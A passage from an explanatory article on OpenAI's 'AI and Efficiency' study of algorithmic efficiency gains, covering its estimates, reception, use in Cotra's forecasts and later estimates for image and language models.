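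To combine the two trends, they use the idea of effective compute: physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. They ask how much compute somebody would have needed to reach 2018 results by scaling up 2012 models. Scaling up includes more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". Their estimate for 2012 to 2018 is

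300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

"AI and Efficiency" uses a 25-fold efficiency gain for this estimate because ShuffleNet v2 held the record in 2018. EfficientNet raised the record to 44-fold in 2019, after the 2012–2018 period the estimate covers. The 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings and the 25-fold efficiency gain is between four and five, so algorithms account for roughly a fifth of the total doublings.

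Hernandez and Brown warn that this estimate is more speculative than the rest of the paper because of the factor of 25. The 300,000 applies automatically, since they define the systems of interest as those close to the largest of 2018. But the 25 comes from small image classifiers that reached a 2012 performance standard. Nobody had shown that the same ideas saved the same proportion of compute in a Go program or a large language system. An idea can also save more at one scale than at another, so even for images the factor might differ at the level of the best 2018 classifiers.

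"AI and Efficiency" says the 25-fold estimate is probably too low, citing faster gains in translation, Go and Dota. It acknowledges that some progress is specific to image recognition, but says this probably matters less than the gains its method cannot measure. The 7.5-million-fold figure is best read as an illustration of how growth in algorithmic efficiency and computing power combine.

### Gains before the first measurement

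Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold estimate is too low, mainly because it leaves out the gain from AlexNet being the first to reach its level of accuracy. They argue that scaling up an older method to match AlexNet would have taken far more compute, and that the ideas that made AlexNet possible deserve credit for the difference. They suggest that such first-time achievements might represent a gain of 100-fold or more.

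Their first example is that DQN, a 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games, could "easily" have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, to play Go at the same level. Their second is that, if one goes back far enough, the alternative to any modern algorithm is brute-force search, which would never finish for many problems.

Some of the study's own results support the argument. VGG-11, for example, counts as less efficient than AlexNet even though it reached a higher final accuracy. AlexNet gained only 0.3 percentage points in its last 28 epochs, so training it for longer would not have closed the gap.

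Seq2Seq allows a rough estimate of the size of these hidden gains. Sutskever and colleagues found that feeding in the words of each sentence in reverse order raised a single network's score from 26.2 to 30.6 BLEU, with essentially no extra compute. Combining five such networks, which took five times the compute, raised the score by a similar amount, from 30.6 to 34.8. By this comparison, reversing the words was worth about a fivefold increase in compute, and the 61-fold figure leaves it out because it came before the first measured point. The comparison is crude, because equal BLEU gains are not equally hard and a single larger network might have used the compute better. Still, the gain was real and measurable, and reversing the words was only one of the ideas that went into Seq2Seq.

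The claim of 100-fold or more has much weaker support. Hernandez and Brown do not calculate the DQN figure. The brute-force example is weak evidence because the same reasoning would give almost any program an astronomical gain, and they admit that such a number might not mean much. The example also has no starting date, so its gain cannot be converted to a yearly rate and compared with the 16-month figure. New hardware helped with first achievements too. OpenAI noted in "AI and Compute" that few researchers used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012, and AlexNet trained on two of them.

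"AI and Efficiency" is probably right that its 44-fold figure misses some progress, but it doesn't establish how much. It proposes plotting an old model's performance against its training compute, then extending the curve to estimate how much compute the model would have needed to reach modern results.

### How far the trend might extend

All the tasks in the study had attracted heavy investment and seen undisputed progress. Hernandez and Brown expect efficiency to improve at similar rates on other tasks of this kind, but call it an open question whether the trend holds more widely. Most of the ideas they credit for the gains, such as batch normalization and residual connections, are not specific to images, but they think these might bring only small gains on some tasks, such as certain reasoning tasks.

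The pace may also have depended on growing budgets. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. The paper cites economists who found that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If algorithmic progress works the same way, continuing to double efficiency every 16 months would take more and more effort.

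Hernandez and Brown declined to forecast whether the trend would continue, because a credible forecast would be a large project in itself. They noted that Moore's law was proposed when chips had only 64 transistors, or six doublings, and that naively extending it would have predicted personal computers and smartphones. Their own data covered about five and a half doublings. They thought that if the trend continued for decades, it could greatly change long-term expectations about AI.

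They also said that gains of only about twofold every five years, nearly four times slower than the rate they measured, would be a sign that progress had slowed. Such a slowdown would take time to recognise, because the ImageNet record rose almost fivefold in 2017 after two and a half years without improvement.

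## How was the analysis received, and how has the 16-month figure held up?

The Register published *When the chips are down, thank goodness for software engineers* on 6 May 2020, the day after OpenAI's post. The headline drew on the comparison with Moore's law, but The Register also reported that new models were getting more expensive to train. AI21, an Israeli group that works on language, had estimated that training a language model with 110 million parameters cost $2,500 to $50,000, and that training one with 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2, cost $80,000 to $1.6 million. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and cost 32 times as much. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because the cost of reaching an old standard can fall while laboratories spend more and more to reach new ones.

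VentureBeat (2020) led with OpenAI's plan to keep a public record of the most efficient models, and noted that others had already asked for something similar. In 2019, a group from the Allen Institute for AI and two American universities had urged researchers to report efficiency alongside accuracy. Others had proposed an energy analysis of the whole industry and a standard for computation per watt.

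VentureBeat also quoted OpenAI's advice that governments should fund more compute for universities, so academics could reproduce and extend industry research. The 44-fold figure is an odd basis for that advice, since it means old results took much less compute to reproduce than before. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hernandez drew the same conclusion from "AI and Compute", which supports it better because the largest experiments were moving out of academics' reach. He wanted academics "to have particle accelerators too".

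### The public tracker

OpenAI set up the record on GitHub, with two tables for image recognition and two for translation. Researchers could add an entry by updating the relevant table and supplying their calculations. As of January 2025, nobody had changed OpenAI's repository since 1 June 2020, less than four weeks after the launch. The tables include no network newer than EfficientNet, which dates from 2019.

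A successful tracker might have made the measure less reliable, because a public ranking would have given people a reason to optimise it. Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, had tried to minimise the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and that the number was perhaps more reliable for that reason. He was alluding to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people try to optimise it.

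The NanoGPT speedrun now resembles what OpenAI had planned. Contestants race to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, values such contests because many people have contributed over a long period, which roughly indicates how much human effort each improvement took. However, the speedrun ranks entries by time, whereas OpenAI's tables ranked them by FLOP.

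### Was the result surprising?

Hernandez said in the interview that the AI researchers he talked to expected a gain of about tenfold. At that point he was citing ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, and he said even that was a lower bound.

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, covered the study on 13 May 2020. Its reviewer, Flo, called the paper strong evidence against the idea that AI had made little algorithmic progress, and found the numbers "surprisingly high". But Flo also objected that plentiful compute lets researchers try many more settings, and would not really call the resulting gains algorithmic. EfficientNet, for example, was the product of an automated search. Flo also wanted to see a similar measurement of how much experience game-playing and robotic systems need to learn. Dorner published such a measurement in 2021 and found doubling times of 5 to 18 months.

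In *May 2020 News* (2020), Gwern Branwen calls the 44-fold gain "unsurprising", citing the long record of speedups in linear programming software. Branwen argues that a first prototype is never the best one, and that people work out afterwards how they should have built it. Branwen takes the gain as a measure of "hardware overhang", meaning that existing computers could already do much more if people knew better methods.

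John Wentworth reached a similar view from experience as a programmer. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, Wentworth describes making a chemistry simulation about 100 times faster in three days by rewriting it in another programming language. Another program counted which French and English words occurred together by checking every possible pair of words against every sentence. Reversing the order of the search cut the work from about 90 trillion steps to 10 million. Wentworth concluded that a 44-fold gain in seven years, without any revolutionary breakthrough, was normal.

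These stories are about code that nobody had tried hard to improve, and Wentworth picked them because the gains were large. Thousands of researchers had worked on image classifiers, although few were trying to save training compute. One commenter replied that ordinary software had, if anything, become less efficient, because faster chips made inefficient code less of a problem. Wentworth didn't claim much certainty and offered the stories only to make the OpenAI result plausible.

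### Use in forecasts

The figure had its largest influence through a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much compute such a system would need. She then estimated how fast that requirement would fall and how fast the available compute would grow.

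Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown for the first of these rates. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Grace's 2013 survey, most of which predated the boom in neural networks. Instead of using the 16-month figure directly, the report assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the biological comparison, and that the total gain could not exceed a factor of between 100 and 100,000.

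Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander, quotes the reasons for the slower rate. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that large groups of researchers could work directly to improve. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so its cost could fall only indirectly, through ideas developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total cost halved. Cotra admitted to having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and invited readers to change the assumption.

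Cotra's assumed rate of progress turned out to be too slow. Alexander compares it with later figures from Epoch AI, which John Crox compiled in 2025. Cotra's rate amounted to a gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch estimated a threefold gain each year. Cotra's forecast had centred on the 2050s. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the resulting date was 2030.

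Alexander mostly blames the 2020 study, whose number he elsewhere calls "woefully low". But halving the required compute every 16 months is an efficiency gain of 68% a year, more than twice Cotra's 30%. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment explains nearly a third of the gap between her 30% a year and Epoch's threefold a year. The rest is the difference between the ImageNet and Epoch figures. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained early on that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper about ImageNet classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, expected faster progress and objected to single fixed values because a range would have shown the uncertainty.

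Other forecasters extrapolated the 16-month trend, which Hernandez and Brown had declined to do. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* combines it with trends in budgets and hardware to estimate the equivalent compute of the leading models of 2030. If the compute needed kept halving every 16 months for ten more years, efficiency would increase about 180-fold.

### A second estimate for images

Erdil and Besiroglu based their 2022 estimate of nine months on published results for 124 image classifiers, rather than on retraining old networks. They worked out how much compute each classifier had used and fitted a statistical model to the whole set. They left out re-implementations of old networks, which Hernandez and Brown had relied on. They also left out networks that came from an automated architecture search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet.

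In their model, a network's accuracy depends on an effective budget of compute and an effective budget of data. The compute part is

effective compute (log) = constant + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(training compute).

Doubling the training compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159, equivalent to about one and a half doublings, or one roughly every eight months. The nine-month figure is the average from repeating the fit on many resampled versions of the data.

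The model also attributes 65% of the accuracy improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to algorithms and 35% to compute. Between AlexNet and the largest networks in the set, algorithms and compute each account for a little over 40% of the improvement, and extra data accounts for most of the rest. Nearly all of the algorithmic contribution came from better use of compute rather than of data.

Nine months is a good deal shorter than 16, and Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. More compute alone soon brings an old method up to an easy standard, which leaves little for better algorithms to add, while an old method might never reach a hard standard at any price. They calculated the halving time for several levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is correct:

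| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude that the choice of target can change the answer about tenfold. But almost all of that variation comes from the last row, where the 88% target is slightly above what the best networks without extra training data had achieved. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, the model gives a halving time of about 7.7 months. (The main text gives AlexNet's accuracy as 36.7%, which appears to be the error rate.) That is only half of Hernandez and Brown's figure, so the easy target can't explain the gap between the two studies. Hernandez and Brown also checked the rate at ResNet-50's accuracy and got a result close to their first one. This evidence also weakens Alexander's explanation for Cotra's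 error, that AlexNet was an easy task.

The second explanation is that re-implemented networks benefit from modern software, such as Nvidia's libraries of fast routines, which makes the old networks look better than they were. Such libraries do shorten running time, but they don't reduce the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. Better starting values are a more plausible source of the same bias because they can reduce the number of epochs, and Hernandez and Brown believed their AlexNet had better starting values.

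The difference in training recipes may matter more. Hernandez and Brown used nearly the same recipe for every network except EfficientNet, so their trend leaves out most improvements in training methods. Erdil and Besiroglu used published scores, which each team had obtained with its own recipe. Using published scores should make progress look faster, though neither study tested by how much.

The 95% interval for the later estimate, 4 to 25 months, includes 16 months, so the two results are compatible. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to do otherwise, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant.

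### Language models

In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied a similar statistical approach to language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Ho's later survey, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives this rate as a threefold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. It also reports a serious objection from Parker Whitfill, which is that the model is built on the assumption that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given time. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

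Dario Amodei, who had worked on "AI and Compute" with Hernandez and now runs Anthropic, updated the 2020 figure in January 2025. He gave the original as 1.68-fold a year, which is the same as halving every 16 months, and guessed that the current rate was about fourfold a year, or halving every six months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) lists Amodei's guess alongside the eight-month estimate and a third figure of about threefold a year, or halving every seven and a half months. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent measurements would give, because Amodei's figure is an informal guess and the third is derived from the falling price of using models, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.

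Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked which inventions had produced the gains. Like Hernandez and Brown, they ran experiments. They trained small language models, removed one modern feature at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most features saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the standard design for language before the Transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. This supports Hernandez and Brown's caution about multiplying the contributions of individual ideas.

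The advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage there. Better advice on dividing compute between a larger network and more training text added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain since 2012, which was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

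So a rapid rise in measured efficiency may largely reflect growing budgets, which let laboratories get more out of a few old inventions. But the 352 figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change it a great deal.

If image classifiers behave in the same way, Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain understates how much better algorithms helped the largest systems. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² for a leading model of 2023. For language models at 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a gain of perhaps only 20-fold, less than Moore's law would have produced. Their results also depend on the baseline, since the same series of recent models improves by 63% a year when they compare it with LSTMs and not at all when they compare it with ordinary Transformers.

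### Catching up and moving ahead

The fastest estimates are for catch-up progress, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, defines as the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model already had. Progress at the frontier means using better methods to reach capabilities that no model has had before. Scher's headline figure, a 60-fold gain a year, is an average over several capability levels. The median is 16-fold, and Scher expects a 20-fold gain in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

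Catching up can be easier because developers can train a new model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model, a method known as distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers can't use distillation to surpass the strongest model, because they would have no stronger model to train on.

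Hernandez and Brown also measured catch-up progress, since every network after AlexNet was matching a standard AlexNet had already set. But all their networks were trained on the same images, which ruled out gains from better data or a stronger teacher model. Those gains may be most of what recent studies of language models have measured. Ho now thinks that better data accounts for most of the improvement, and prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress". His best guess for the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This includes gains from the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the group's research, lists no newer estimate of the overall rate.

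The gains also depend on the task. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland found gains of roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on most language tests but more than tenfold in mathematics and coding.

Of the later estimates, only Erdil and Besiroglu's covers the same quantity as Hernandez and Brown's, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet. But it includes some networks that were trained on extra images.

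| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | Main difference from the 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7-fold | 16 months | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | Statistical model of published results |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 8 months | Language; training data varies |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months | Informal guess about current AI |
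| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.1-fold | 11 months | Language; gain at a compute level that rises each year |
| MIRI, 2025 (median) | 16-fold | 3 months | Language; includes better data |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 4 months | Language; includes better data and later stages of training |
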